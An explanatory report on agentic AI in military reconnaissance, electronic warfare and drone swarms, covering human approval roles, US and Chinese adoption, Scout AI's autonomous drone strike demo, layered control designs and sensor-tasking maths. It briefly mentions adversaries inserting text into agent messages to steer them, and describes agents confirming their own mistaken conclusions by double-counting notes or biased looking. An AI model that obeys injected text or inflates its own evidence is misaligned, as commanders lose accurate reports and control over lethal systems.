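# Agentic AI in military systems: electronic warfare, drone swarms and reconnaissance

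## What agentic AI means in a military system

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools, sensors or other programs to carry them out. Agentic AI refers to systems made up of one or more such agents. In larger systems, an orchestrator splits a task into parts, assigns them to sub-agents that gather data, analyse it or propose a decision, and combines the results. Armed forces are developing agentic systems for reconnaissance, electronic warfare and the control of drone swarms. These systems build on several decades of older automation and are not always easy to distinguish from it.

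### An agent beside a classifier, an autopilot and a chatbot

A group of warships needs a shared chart of every vessel around it, which navies call the common operating picture. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps this chart current. It combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarines' acoustic sensors and reports from allies. It also finds gaps in the picture, queries the platform best placed to fill them, and retains what it has gathered from one watch of officers to the next.

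Suppose radar shows a ship that sends no signal on the Automatic Identification System, which merchant vessels use to report their identity and position by radio. Given a photograph of the ship, a classifier can return a label, such as "tanker", with a probability. Someone else has to obtain the photograph and decide how to use the label. An autopilot can fly the aircraft carrying the camera along a route that a person has set, correcting for wind and holding altitude. A simple chatbot can answer an officer's question about tankers of that type but does nothing further.

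The agent is instructed only to keep the picture current. It might send a drone for a closer look, run the classifier on the images, search last night's reports for the same ship, find that two of them conflict, and request a second pass before changing the chart. Nobody specified that sequence in advance, and it would be different on another night. The agent still uses the classifier and the autopilot as tools.

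The boundaries are soft, all the same. Many commercial chatbots now search the web and run programs, which makes them agents of a modest sort. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a continuum and describe it by four faculties, which they take from a 1995 paper by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings:

- Autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention.
- Reactivity: it responds to changes around it, including ones that nobody anticipated.
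- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards an objective that an operator has supplied without saying how to reach it.
- Social ability: it communicates with people and other systems, and can allocate tasks to further copies of itself.

An autopilot has much of the first faculty, some of the second and almost none of the other two. A reader can therefore infer little about whether a system is agentic from the word "autonomous", which is more common than "agentic" in military announcements.

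### The decision cycle and the person's place in it

Keeping the chart is part of command and control, a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. The usual model of combat decisions is the OODA loop of US Air Force colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act, and then observe what has changed. Boyd argued that the side that completes this cycle faster gains an advantage because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. Orientation is especially important in his account because it uses experience and context to interpret observations and also guides what the observer looks at next. In the maritime case, the sensors observe, and merging their reports into one picture is orientation. Someone must then decide what to do about the silent ship and do it.

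The loop describes a single decision-maker. As Richard and colleagues point out, it leaves out who holds authority for what and how headquarters at different levels deal with one another. That omission starts to matter with agents, because a system that chooses which sensor to query is making an important decision even if its role is formally only to observe. Its choice determines what information the commander has to reason with.

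Military writers use the same loop to describe the human's role. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each action. With a person on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval, but the person can watch and stop it. A person out of the loop can do neither once the system has started. These roles apply to individual actions, so one system can involve all three. The maritime agent might redirect a drone with nobody watching, redraw the chart while the watch officer monitors it, and need the officer's explicit approval before anything on the chart becomes a target. Saying that "a human is in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying which actions the human approves.

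A decision aid finds, sorts, ranks or recommends, and a person acts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) counts the US Maven Smart System, Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Lavender and Gospel among the decision support systems. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it, which is in substance the definition in the US directive on autonomous weapons. The difference is the connection to a weapon and the authority to use it, which have little to do with how sophisticated the software is. If a navy connected its maritime picture software to a missile launcher and removed the approval step, the software would become part of an autonomous weapon system without any change to its analysis.

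### Reconnaissance, electronic warfare and drone swarms

Reconnaissance means gathering information about an opponent or an area with satellites, aircraft, ground sensors or people. Modern sensors produce far more data than analysts can look at, which is why Probasco and colleagues call this work a promising field for AI. Attention is limited, so someone has to choose which image to open and where to point the next sensor.

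Electronic warfare is the use of radio and radar energy to sense, disrupt or deceive an opponent, and to protect against an opponent doing the same. Its tools include receivers that identify a radar by its pulses, jammers that drown out a drone's control link, and decoys that return a false echo. Opponents change frequencies and signal patterns to evade these tools, so a fixed library of known signals quickly goes out of date.

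A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. They exchange data about their positions and actions, and when one drops out, the others can take over its part. Thirty drones flown by thirty pilots are not a swarm, and neither are the hundreds in a light show, where each drone follows a preprogrammed path.

These fields overlap. A swarm may carry cameras and jammers, and jamming is a standard way to stop both swarms and reconnaissance drones. The fields also share two conditions. Communications are contested, so a machine can lose contact with its operator or with other machines at a critical moment. Time is also short, since an approaching missile or an unfamiliar radar may leave only seconds to respond. These conditions give designers a reason to move more of the decision into the machine. They also weaken supervision by a person on the loop, who cannot intervene if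 he has lost contact with the machine or has not had time to understand what it is doing.

### From ship guns to language models

Militaries automated split-second decisions decades ago. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, has an automatic mode in which it can search for an incoming missile, track it and open fire. Its engineers defined in advance what counts as a threat, using measures such as speed and heading. Phalanx in this mode meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system but is hardly agentic. The long-range reconnaissance drones of the 1990s automated flight along a set route. The American Global Hawk, which first flew in 1998, follows a programmed route for many hours while people on the ground interpret its sensor data.

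In 2017 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began Project Maven. The project used drone video to train machine-learning software to mark vehicles and people for analysts, who still made every decision about what to do next. The military now uses the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project. The department's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office describes it as a tactical platform that analyses and fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time.

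The present stage began around 2023 with large language models, neural networks that learn from text and often from images. Such a model can turn an instruction in ordinary language into a list of steps, call other programs to carry them out, read the results and revise the list. By mid-2025, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025) described a growing shift in the Pentagon from isolated AI tools to integrated systems. Over this whole history, developers have specified less and less of what the machine will do. The engineers of Phalanx wrote rules for the entire sequence. Project Maven's developers set the task and let the software learn to recognise a truck from examples. The developers of an agent may specify little more than the goal, the available tools and some limits.

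### Where adoption stands

Public statements about military AI do not distinguish between fielded, tested, announced and proposed systems. Units use a fielded system in regular service. A tested system has been through a trial or demonstration. An announced system has a public commitment from some authority, and a proposed one exists as a plan, a bill or a request to industry.

The broadest American commitment is the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum to senior leaders and commanders that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single accountable leader. The department's accompanying press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, groups the projects into warfighting,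 intelligence and office work.

| Project | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology firms compete to find ways of fighting with and against AI | Announced |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support | Announced; launched as a programme in June 2026 |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation, linked to development and operations | Announced |
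| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours | Announced |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" in place of static postures | Announced |
| GenAI.mil | Access to commercial models such as Gemini and Grok for all staff | Fielded |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for building and deploying agents in office workflows | Announced |

The one fielded item gives staff access to general-purpose models, which is quite different from using agents to manage a battle. Hegseth allowed six months, until early July, for the intended users of each project to give a first demonstration. In September the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office still described all seven projects by their aims, in almost the same words as in January, and listed no results.

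The memorandum's other orders may matter more than the projects, because they apply to the whole department. Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what a system does and what its users intend. The memorandum offers no evidence for this judgement beyond the premise that military AI is a race.

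Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that it is to have "service-like authorities", or powers like those of the Army or the Navy, with a target date of 1 October 2027 for its establishment. Until then, an interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. It is led by Owen West, a former energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) adds that realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will be used to test autonomous systems and determine which to expand. West and Strasiser repeated this principle in a letter of 19 October, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* noted that they gave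 no start date for operational testing.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a one-page memo that the two men issued on 30 November. It called for guidance to the forces by 4 December, talks with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. Accounts differ on how much depends on Congress. Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command must be authorised by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law, though the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander and the special budget and buying powers may need legislation.

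MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported that a Senate committee had backed a command for autonomous systems in June, in a defence bill that also calls for a department-wide "ecosystem" for agentic AI. By December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cast doubt on whether that support would hold. The command has been announced, but its special powers are only proposed. It would also cover uncrewed and robotic systems generally, most of which need not be agentic, so even rapid progress there would be weak evidence that agents are spreading.

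The best public evidence for China comes from procurement requests. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset by hand. The army asked for decision support, tools to merge data from many sensors, and help with targeting, mostly with finding, locating and tracking targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once across more than 200 miles. Another was for an environment in which several models work together on video, images, speech and text, which comes close to the multi-agent designs described above. The researchers think decision support appeals to the Chinese army partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement.

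All of this counts as proposed. The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines often three to six months, which suggests prototypes, and the notices do not show whether any working system resulted. The study also leaves out classified documents and most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles. The same three researchers, from CSET at Georgetown University, returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* with *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes that article and describes the army as "developing" swarms that identify, track and jointly attack targets on their own. Procurement notices support only the weaker claim that the army has asked for such swarms.

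One European example is Britain's Proteus, an uncrewed helicopter that Leonardo built as a demonstrator. It has been tested, but its future is unsettled. According to a news item alongside Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*, Leonardo was still discussing the programme with the Royal Navy and the Ministry of Defence. Proteus demonstrates autonomous flight, but such an aircraft would be part of an agentic system only if its tasks were set by an agent, like the one that keeps the maritime chart, rather than by a crew aboard the ship.

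## How the work is divided among data, analysis and decision agents

Most of an agentic command system is ordinary software arranged around one or more models. Richard and colleagues describe a generic architecture with seven components, drawn from the technical and policy literature, and caution that a real command system may be structured differently. In one of their scenarios, commanders give a campaign objective to a planning system, which returns several courses of action. The components would divide that work roughly as follows.

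| Component | What goes in | What comes out | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator interface | The commander's objective, approvals and corrections | Options, reasons, a view of the work in progress | Nothing directly; it carries a person's authority into the system |
| Orchestrator | The objective, and results from tools and sub-agents | Subtasks, calls to the model, a combined plan | The order of the work and which agent does it |
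| Model | Text, images and other data from the orchestrator | An interpretation or a proposed next step | Nothing until other software acts on the proposal |
| Memory and data | Notes from earlier sessions, documents, unit records | Items that match the current problem | What the model has to reason with |
| Tools | A structured request, such as a database query or a waypoint | Data, a confirmation or an error | Anything the tool reaches, from a file to a drone's route |
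| Sub-agents | One subtask and its context | A partial result, often as text | Whatever their own tools allow |
| Environment | Actions by the system, friendly forces and the opponent | New sensor readings and reports | Whether the plan still fits |

The model by itself only produces output such as text. If it writes that drone 3 should fly to the ridge, the drone doesn't move until the orchestrator matches that sentence to a tool, fills in the coordinates and calls the tool. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe a program they built for civilian drones. It sends the model the operator's request with a list of 98 available tools, runs the tools the model selects and sends back the results. It repeats these steps until the model's output marks the mission as complete.

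The system's tools therefore limit what it can do in the world. Richard and colleagues give the example of software that proposes moving units around a theatre of operations. It would use whatever authority its tools made possible, whether or not a commander had granted it. Connecting a new tool, which can look like routine integration work, may give the software a decision that an officer used to make.

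Memory has a less visible influence. In the maritime example, the software passes its inferences to the next watch along with the original observations, without marking which are which. An officer coming on duty who finds a contact labelled "tanker" cannot tell whether an aircrew identified the ship or the software inferred its type.

### Dividing the work by function or by vehicle

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automation, divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Data, analysis and decision agents handle the first three stages respectively, and tools and vehicles handle the last.

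In practice, the division of work varies between systems. The planning system of Richard and colleagues has three sub-agents, one for the supplies a force would need, one for strike options and one for the intelligence it should collect. Each gathers data, analyses it and makes a proposal. The orchestrator then has to fit the proposals together, which accounts for much of the difficulty. If the strike option assumes more fuel than the supply estimate provides, one of the two sub-agents has to start again.

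These agents often exchange results in ordinary language instead of fixed data formats, so a new sub-agent can join without months of work on a common format. But ordinary language is less precise, and a summary can drop the "probably" that an analyst attached to a finding. An opponent who manages to insert text into a message can also try to steer the agent that reads it.

Designers can also divide the work by vehicle. Each drone or truck then carries an agent that senses, interprets and decides within its own task, and the orchestrator coordinates only the group as a whole. The best-known public demonstration of an agentic strike used this arrangement.

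### From a commander's sentence to a vehicle's controls

Scout AI is a Californian start-up that Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded in 2024 to build AI agents for uncrewed military vehicles. On 18 February 2026 it released a video of its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator directing a ground vehicle and several drones against an unarmed truck in central California. Scout AI (2026) describes the stages of the mission in its announcement. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, adds the sizes of the models and an account of the strike, drawing on what Adcock told *Wired*. Put together, the two accounts give this sequence:

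1. The commander enters an objective in ordinary language.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training, drafts a mission plan. The commander approves it.
3. The orchestrator assigns a task to each vehicle. It also writes instructions in JSON, a structured text format that programs can parse, to suit each vehicle's existing software interface.
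4. Models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones turn these tasks into smaller commands for the driving and flight-control software.
5. The ground vehicle drives to a waypoint and releases its drones. When one of them identifies the truck, the orchestrator redirects the others.
6. One drone receives clearance from the software, flies into the truck and detonates its charge. The system then assesses the damage.

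Scout AI mentions both natural-language tasks and JSON but doesn't explain how they fit together. Most likely, the on-board models receive the natural-language tasks and the older vehicle software receives the JSON. The company says it left the flight controllers and driving software unmodified. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports that Fury relies mainly on ordinary cameras, which emit no signal, and uses no radar or laser ranging.

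The data, analysis and decision roles are present here, but not as separate agents. Cameras and telemetry supply the data. A drone's on-board model recognises the truck, which is analysis. The orchestrator merges the reports into a common picture and decides which vehicle does what next. The on-board models also make small decisions about how to carry out each task.

Almost everything known about the strike comes from Scout AI, which chose the site and the target and edited the film. The company does not say how many attempts it made, so the video shows that the sequence can work but not how often it does. OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock’s Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war* carries part of a *TechCrunch* report from a visit, at Scout AI's invitation, to a military base in central California, where journalists saw four-seat all-terrain vehicles driving hillside trails to train the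 company's models. That report supports the claim about off-road driving but has little bearing on whether a drone can pick out the right truck, particularly when an opponent has tried to hide it or has parked a similar one nearby.

The accounts also seem to conflict over the human role. Scout AI says that the commander approves the plan and that a person stays in the loop "for supervision". Jacobs writes that the strike ran without real-time human intervention. Both can be true if the commander approved the plan once, before any vehicle moved, and only watched after that. The commander would then have been in the loop for the plan and at most on the loop for the explosion.

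How much the commander decided with that single approval depends on what the plan contained, which is unclear from the public accounts. If it specified a particular truck and its location, the commander approved something close to a specific strike. If it gave only a description and a search area, the software selected the target, and the system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

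In an exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, human approval came much later in the sequence. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent out four autonomous ground vehicles, one scouting ahead while the other three waited to give cover. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles moved and detected targets on their own, but that a person had to approve every engagement. They fired a simulated rocket. The Fort Knox vehicles may therefore have been as autonomous as Scout AI's up to the last step, and the two trials differ mainly in whether a person acted at that step.

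Fury counts as tested. According to Jacobs, the company expected to need at least another year of development before deploying it. The company has raised $100 million and won $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year, according to Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare*.

### Why the layers run at different speeds

A small drone is unstable, so its autopilot typically corrects its balance hundreds of times a second. A language model generates its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time and may need seconds to finish, so using one in that control loop would crash the aircraft.

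*Intelligent Multi-UAV Navigation in ITNTNs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports quantitative results for a layered design, simulated with up to 30 civilian drones. The drones share an air corridor and have to keep their radio links while avoiding one another. An orchestrator on a high-altitude platform monitors the whole network, and each drone carries its own smaller model.

| Where it runs | Software | Runs every | Output |
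|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude platform | Language model, 122 billion parameters | 5 seconds | Instructions to move drones' links from crowded base stations |
| Each drone | Language model, 9 billion parameters | 1 second | Three weights that set the drone's priorities |
| Each drone | Small neural network, trained by trial and error | 0.05 seconds | Rotor speeds and choice of radio station |

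By the paper's estimate, the smaller language model needs 0.6 seconds for a short reply, and the larger one needs 2.55 seconds including transmission. Each interval in the table is longer than the corresponding delay, so an answer arrives before the next one is due. But a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 12 metres in 0.6 seconds, which is more than the 7.2 metres to the nearest other drone in one of the paper's examples.

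The smaller language model therefore never touches the rotors. It adjusts the score that the fast controller tries to maximise:

score = *a* × progress + *b* × link quality + *c* × safety

The three weights add up to 1, and the safety term is a heavy penalty for coming too close to another drone. Software first converts the sensor readings into words such as "safe", "warning" or "critical", because long strings of decimals slow the language model down and degrade its reasoning. With a neighbour in the warning zone and a stable link, the model might set the weights to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, which makes separation count much more than progress. The controller then makes 20 adjustments before the next set of weights is due, and if the model is late, it keeps using the old ones.

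In other designs, the slow planner gives the fast controller a different kind of instruction. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey, lists planners that mark a region in a camera image, name the next point on a map of connected places, or give an exact position and orientation. An exact position is the easiest for the flight controller to use, but it requires the planner to reason accurately about the whole scene. Vaguer instructions leave more of the interpretation to the software on the aircraft.

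A single network could in principle turn an instruction and a camera image directly into flight commands, but *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) notes that such networks may struggle with long plans and are difficult to verify for safety. Separate layers at least give engineers a place to insert a check. In *PEACE* (2026), a language model writes a plan in a fixed format, and an independent safety service examines every motion command before it reaches the motors. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model as an untrusted commander for the same reason. Their server validates each command and enforces its own geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. In 110 trials of this boundary, no aircraft left the permitted zone.

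Language models thus tend to work in the upper layers, while conventional or specially trained controllers handle the lowest one. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) found them directly controlling flight in only 5.4% of cases among researchers and 10.7% among developers. Researchers mostly ran the model off the aircraft, while developers preferred to run it on board to advise the flight controller.

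The model's location matters most when the communications link fails. The aircraft must carry its own stabilisation and collision avoidance software, and enough information about the current task to continue or end it safely. It also needs a standing rule for what to do when it loses contact, such as circling, returning or landing. An onboard language model could do more, such as choosing a new route to the same place. Fury's smaller models would allow this, and Scout AI says the system works with degraded communications, but its account of the demonstration includes no jamming.

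An experiment by Ramos Silva and Burke shows why it also matters where the mission record is kept. A scripted program started a 37.8-minute mission and lost its connection for four minutes, but the mission continued because the server held the plan and tracked its progress. When a language model supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. In the multi-step missions, the starting point, the legs of the route and the test for completion existed only in the text the model was working from. The tools reported on the "mission" when they had information about only one leg, and the models acted on those reports. The researchers acknowledge that their own software was partly at fault. They conclude that whichever component holds the mission's state should also report its status. The experiment interrupted the commanding program rather than a drone's radio link, so it is weaker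 evidence about drones whose links an opponent has jammed.

### Systems that stop at advice

In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and four colleagues at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica (2026) describe a system for the country's navy, army and air force. They want the software to stop well short of what Fury did. An orchestrator serves commanders and staff officers, and each of the specialised agents under it can use only a restricted set of data and tools. The agents assess threats, maintain a picture of the situation, compare purchasing options and suggest countermeasures. Every recommendation should come with the chain of evidence behind it.

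Any recommendation that would affect an operational or weapon system has to pass a human-approval gate. The design excludes autonomous kinetic or offensive action altogether. Within those limits, the agent's permissions depend on the level at which someone is using it:

| Level | Data available to the agent | What the agent may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, finance and maintenance records | Query and combine data with greater freedom; write reports | No direct effect on operational systems |
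| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level plans | Produce analyses and scenarios | General officers and the defence ministry decide |
| Operational | Command data for a whole theatre | Correlate information and propose courses of action | The operational commander approves |
| Tactical | Sensor data from one platform or unit, possibly live | Issue immediate alerts and suggestions | A person directly controls any effect on weapons |

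At each of these levels the agent only reads, analyses and advises, although the abstract describes systems that "act autonomously". The levels differ mostly in how sensitive the data is and how quickly the advice has to arrive. Limiting the agent to advice makes the proposal much more cautious than Fury, where one approval released a whole sequence of actions.

The gate does not cover the agents' choice of sources, which shapes the officer's decision here as it does with the maritime chart. Evidence chains help with the sources the agent used, but they help less with those it ignored. Whether an officer under time pressure can exercise real judgement at such a gate is a separate and harder question.

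All of this is still a proposal, and no prototype exists. Braga and colleagues suggest building one from existing orchestration software and open models on Brazilian hardware, then testing it in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure, among other things, how long people take to approve recommendations and how often they overrule them. Those figures would be useful well beyond Brazil, because commanders will be tempted to bypass an approval step that takes longer than the time they have to decide.

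Airbus is developing a framework that falls somewhere between giving advice and taking action. The company says it has defined around 90 specialised agents, and its software would select the combination needed for each tactical problem. One agent, a data selector, finds relevant images, sensor readings and text. Another, a tasking agent, triggers drones or satellites to gather more information. Users would give instructions in ordinary language and see the results on a map.

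The tasking agent goes further than the Brazilian design because it moves equipment. It doesn't control a weapon, but a drone sent to look at a hillside may reveal what its owner is interested in, and it can't be used elsewhere in the meantime. Under the Brazilian rules, this would presumably count as an effect on an operational system and need approval. Airbus does not say whether a person would approve each request. Its figure of 90 agents is also weak evidence of progress, since a company can define an agent long before it works reliably.

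### Central, hierarchical and decentralised designs

In a central design, one orchestrator plans for all the sub-agents, which report only to it. The Brazilian proposal is close to this. A single orchestrator can detect when two agents request the same drone, and a single log and approval gate make it easier to establish who authorised what. However, all traffic passes through the orchestrator, so if it fails or an opponent jams the links to it, nothing coordinates the sub-agents.

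Hierarchical designs keep the orchestrator but let lower levels make decisions within the tasks they receive. Fury and the drone network of Yan and colleagues both work this way. The vehicles can continue for a while without contact, and the orchestrator has fewer details to handle, but its picture of what they are doing may be outdated. In a hierarchy with several levels of headquarters, each level also summarizes the information it passes on, which loses some detail.

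A decentralised system, such as a drone swarm, has no permanent leader. The agents divide the tasks among themselves, so losing one agent does not stop the group. This also makes it harder to predict what the group will do, or to tell afterwards which agent made a decision.

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) argue from a Finnish perspective for decentralised military command, because they consider hierarchical planning too slow and rigid against an opponent who keeps changing. They cite the Winter War of 1939, which they think Finland survived through mobility and counterattack and would not have survived in static trenches. They also argue that surprise is brief and that only decentralised command is fast enough to exploit it.

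The history supports decentralised command among people, which differs considerably from decentralised control by software. A Finnish company commander in 1939 understood the purpose of the campaign and could recognise when an order no longer served it, whereas an agent may have only the wording of its task to go on. Liikola and Blomvall themselves allow agents to make tactical adjustments during combat only with sufficient authorisation from someone higher up.

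There is little measured evidence to settle the question. Yan and colleagues report that their hierarchical system had fewer collisions and carried more data than drones that learned by trial and error without an orchestrator. They explain that uncoordinated drones do badly because each picks the best radio station for itself, and together they overload it. But the drones without an orchestrator also lacked the onboard language model, which may account for as much of the gain as the orchestrator does. The simulated corridor also contained no opponent with a reason to attack the platform that carries the orchestrator.

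Authority can be distributed differently from the software. In a coalition scenario from Richard and colleagues, a central orchestrator combines the outputs of several national systems, but each country keeps the right to decide, follows its own rules of engagement and acts through its own chain of command. Conversely, a swarm with no central computer can operate under a single commander's restrictions if every drone stores them before take-off.

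A purely central design looks hard to justify for a force that expects jamming, because it depends on the links that an opponent will attack first. Some form of hierarchy is more plausible, but commanders must then decide in advance what a vehicle may do based on its last instruction. Allowing it to continue searching an area is a fairly easy decision, but it is much harder to decide whether a drone that loses contact after its plan has been approved may carry out the plan when it finds a truck that matches the description.

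## Reconnaissance: from sensor data to target options

Identifying a truck as a possible target depends on work that starts long before a drone reaches it. People or software choose where to point a sensor, detect objects in the data, check them with another sensor, merge the reports into one picture, rank what they have found and present a commander with options. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an object mislabelled early on can reach the commander as an option that looks well supported.

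### Choosing where to look

Sensors collect more data than analysts can review. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An agent that directs sensors therefore needs a way to choose which observations to make. A standard approach is to choose the observation expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

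Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, *H*. Let *X* be the unknown fact, such as whether a missile launcher is on a certain hillside, and *p(x)* the probability of each possible answer:

*H(X)* = −Σ *p(x)* log₂ *p(x)*

The gain from a look *a* is the entropy now minus the entropy the agent expects to remain afterwards:

gain(*a*) = *H(X)* − Σ *p(z | a)* · *H(X | z, a)*

Here *z* is each report the sensor might return. The sum weights the uncertainty that would remain after each report by the probability of that report. The agent computes the gain for every available look and chooses the look with the largest gain.

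If there is a 50% chance that a launcher is on the hillside, the entropy is 1 bit. If the chance is 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so a perfect look is expected to provide about twelve times as much information in the first case. An ordinary camera above thick cloud provides no information in either case, because it would return the same grey image whether or not a launcher was there.

The formula measures only uncertainty, so planners usually add a weight for importance and subtract a penalty for drawbacks such as fuel use and the risk of revealing the sensor. The result also depends on the agent's starting probabilities. If it wrongly assigns a near-zero probability to a launcher being in an area, it will hardly ever look there. An agent built on a language model may choose where to look by reasoning in text, which can leave no probabilities to inspect.

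Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Scale AI sells agentic software to the Pentagon, so the paper is partly a sales document, but it explains the mechanism clearly. A cheap ground sensor picks up a vibration and sends the coordinates to an orchestrator, which turns a high-resolution camera or a drone towards the spot. Using one sensor's detection to decide where another looks is called cross-cueing, and it lets most of the network stay in a low-power state until something happens. The agents also estimate the value of each data stream, giving more bandwidth to the most threatening event and summarising or dropping data from areas that seem less critical.

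### Detection, base rates and the second sensor

Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so only 32% of its 293 alarms are correct. False alarms outnumber correct ones, despite the low error rate, because there are 99 times as many other vehicles as launchers.

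A second sensor of the same quality then checks the 293 contacts. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it confirms about 90 of the 95 launchers and only 4 of the 198 other vehicles, so about 96% of the remaining contacts are launchers. However, the two checks together miss about ten launchers.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. In terms of odds:

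odds after a detection = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds start at 1 to 99. Each detection multiplies them by 47.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.02), to roughly 1 to 2 after one detection and 23 to 1 after two. The second multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent.

An inflatable launcher with the right outline and a heater where the engine should be can fool both a camera and an infrared sensor. For such a decoy, the second sensor's false-alarm rate is close to 100%, so a second detection barely changes the odds that the target is real. The table shows how the result changes with the number of decoys among the first detector's 198 false alarms.

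| Check | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One detector | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Two sensors, no decoys | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Two sensors, 20 decoys fool both | 90 | 24 | 79% |
| Two sensors, 99 decoys fool both | 90 | 101 | 47% |
| Two sensors, 198 decoys fool both | 90 | 198 | 31% |

Even twenty decoys make two-sensor detections considerably less reliable. An agent that still assumes the sensors' errors are independent will report 96% in every two-sensor case, and its own data will not reveal the mistake. Sensors can also share errors without an opponent's involvement, for example when developers trained both detectors on the same mislabelled images.

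The base rate also affects how to interpret a supplier's figures. If half the vehicles in a test set are launchers, 98% of this detector's alarms will be correct, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that number. Error rates also vary with terrain. US officials told Bloomberg that the accuracy of Project Maven's software can drop below 30% in desert such as western Iraq, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The article does not define accuracy or date the figure, so the figure cannot be used in a calculation like the one above, but it is a reason not to use a single error rate everywhere.

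### When an agent chooses its own evidence

Cross-cueing gives the agent some control over the evidence that will test its conclusions, so the agent can confirm a mistaken picture even if no opponent is deceiving it.

The simplest error is counting one observation twice. The first detector flags a truck, and the agent writes "probable launcher" in its notes. An hour later it searches its records, finds the note and treats it as a second source. The probability then rises from 32% to 96%, although nobody has looked at the truck again. The maritime software that passes inferences to the next watch without labelling them as inferences would make this error more likely.

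The agent can also keep looking until a result supports its initial assessment. If each look at an ordinary truck has a 2% chance of a false alarm, an agent that takes ten independent looks and reports only a positive result has an 18% chance of raising one. Similarly, a language model that has labelled a contact a launcher may search old reports for launchers nearby and never retrieve the report that describes a fuel depot.

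The tasking formula introduces a less obvious bias, toward vehicles that are already flagged. In the example, a second look at a flagged vehicle has an expected gain of about 0.7 bits, while even a perfect look at an unflagged one has an expected gain of less than 0.01. The agent will therefore spend its time on the flagged vehicles. The five launchers that the first detector missed will get no second look, even as the picture appears more complete with every check.

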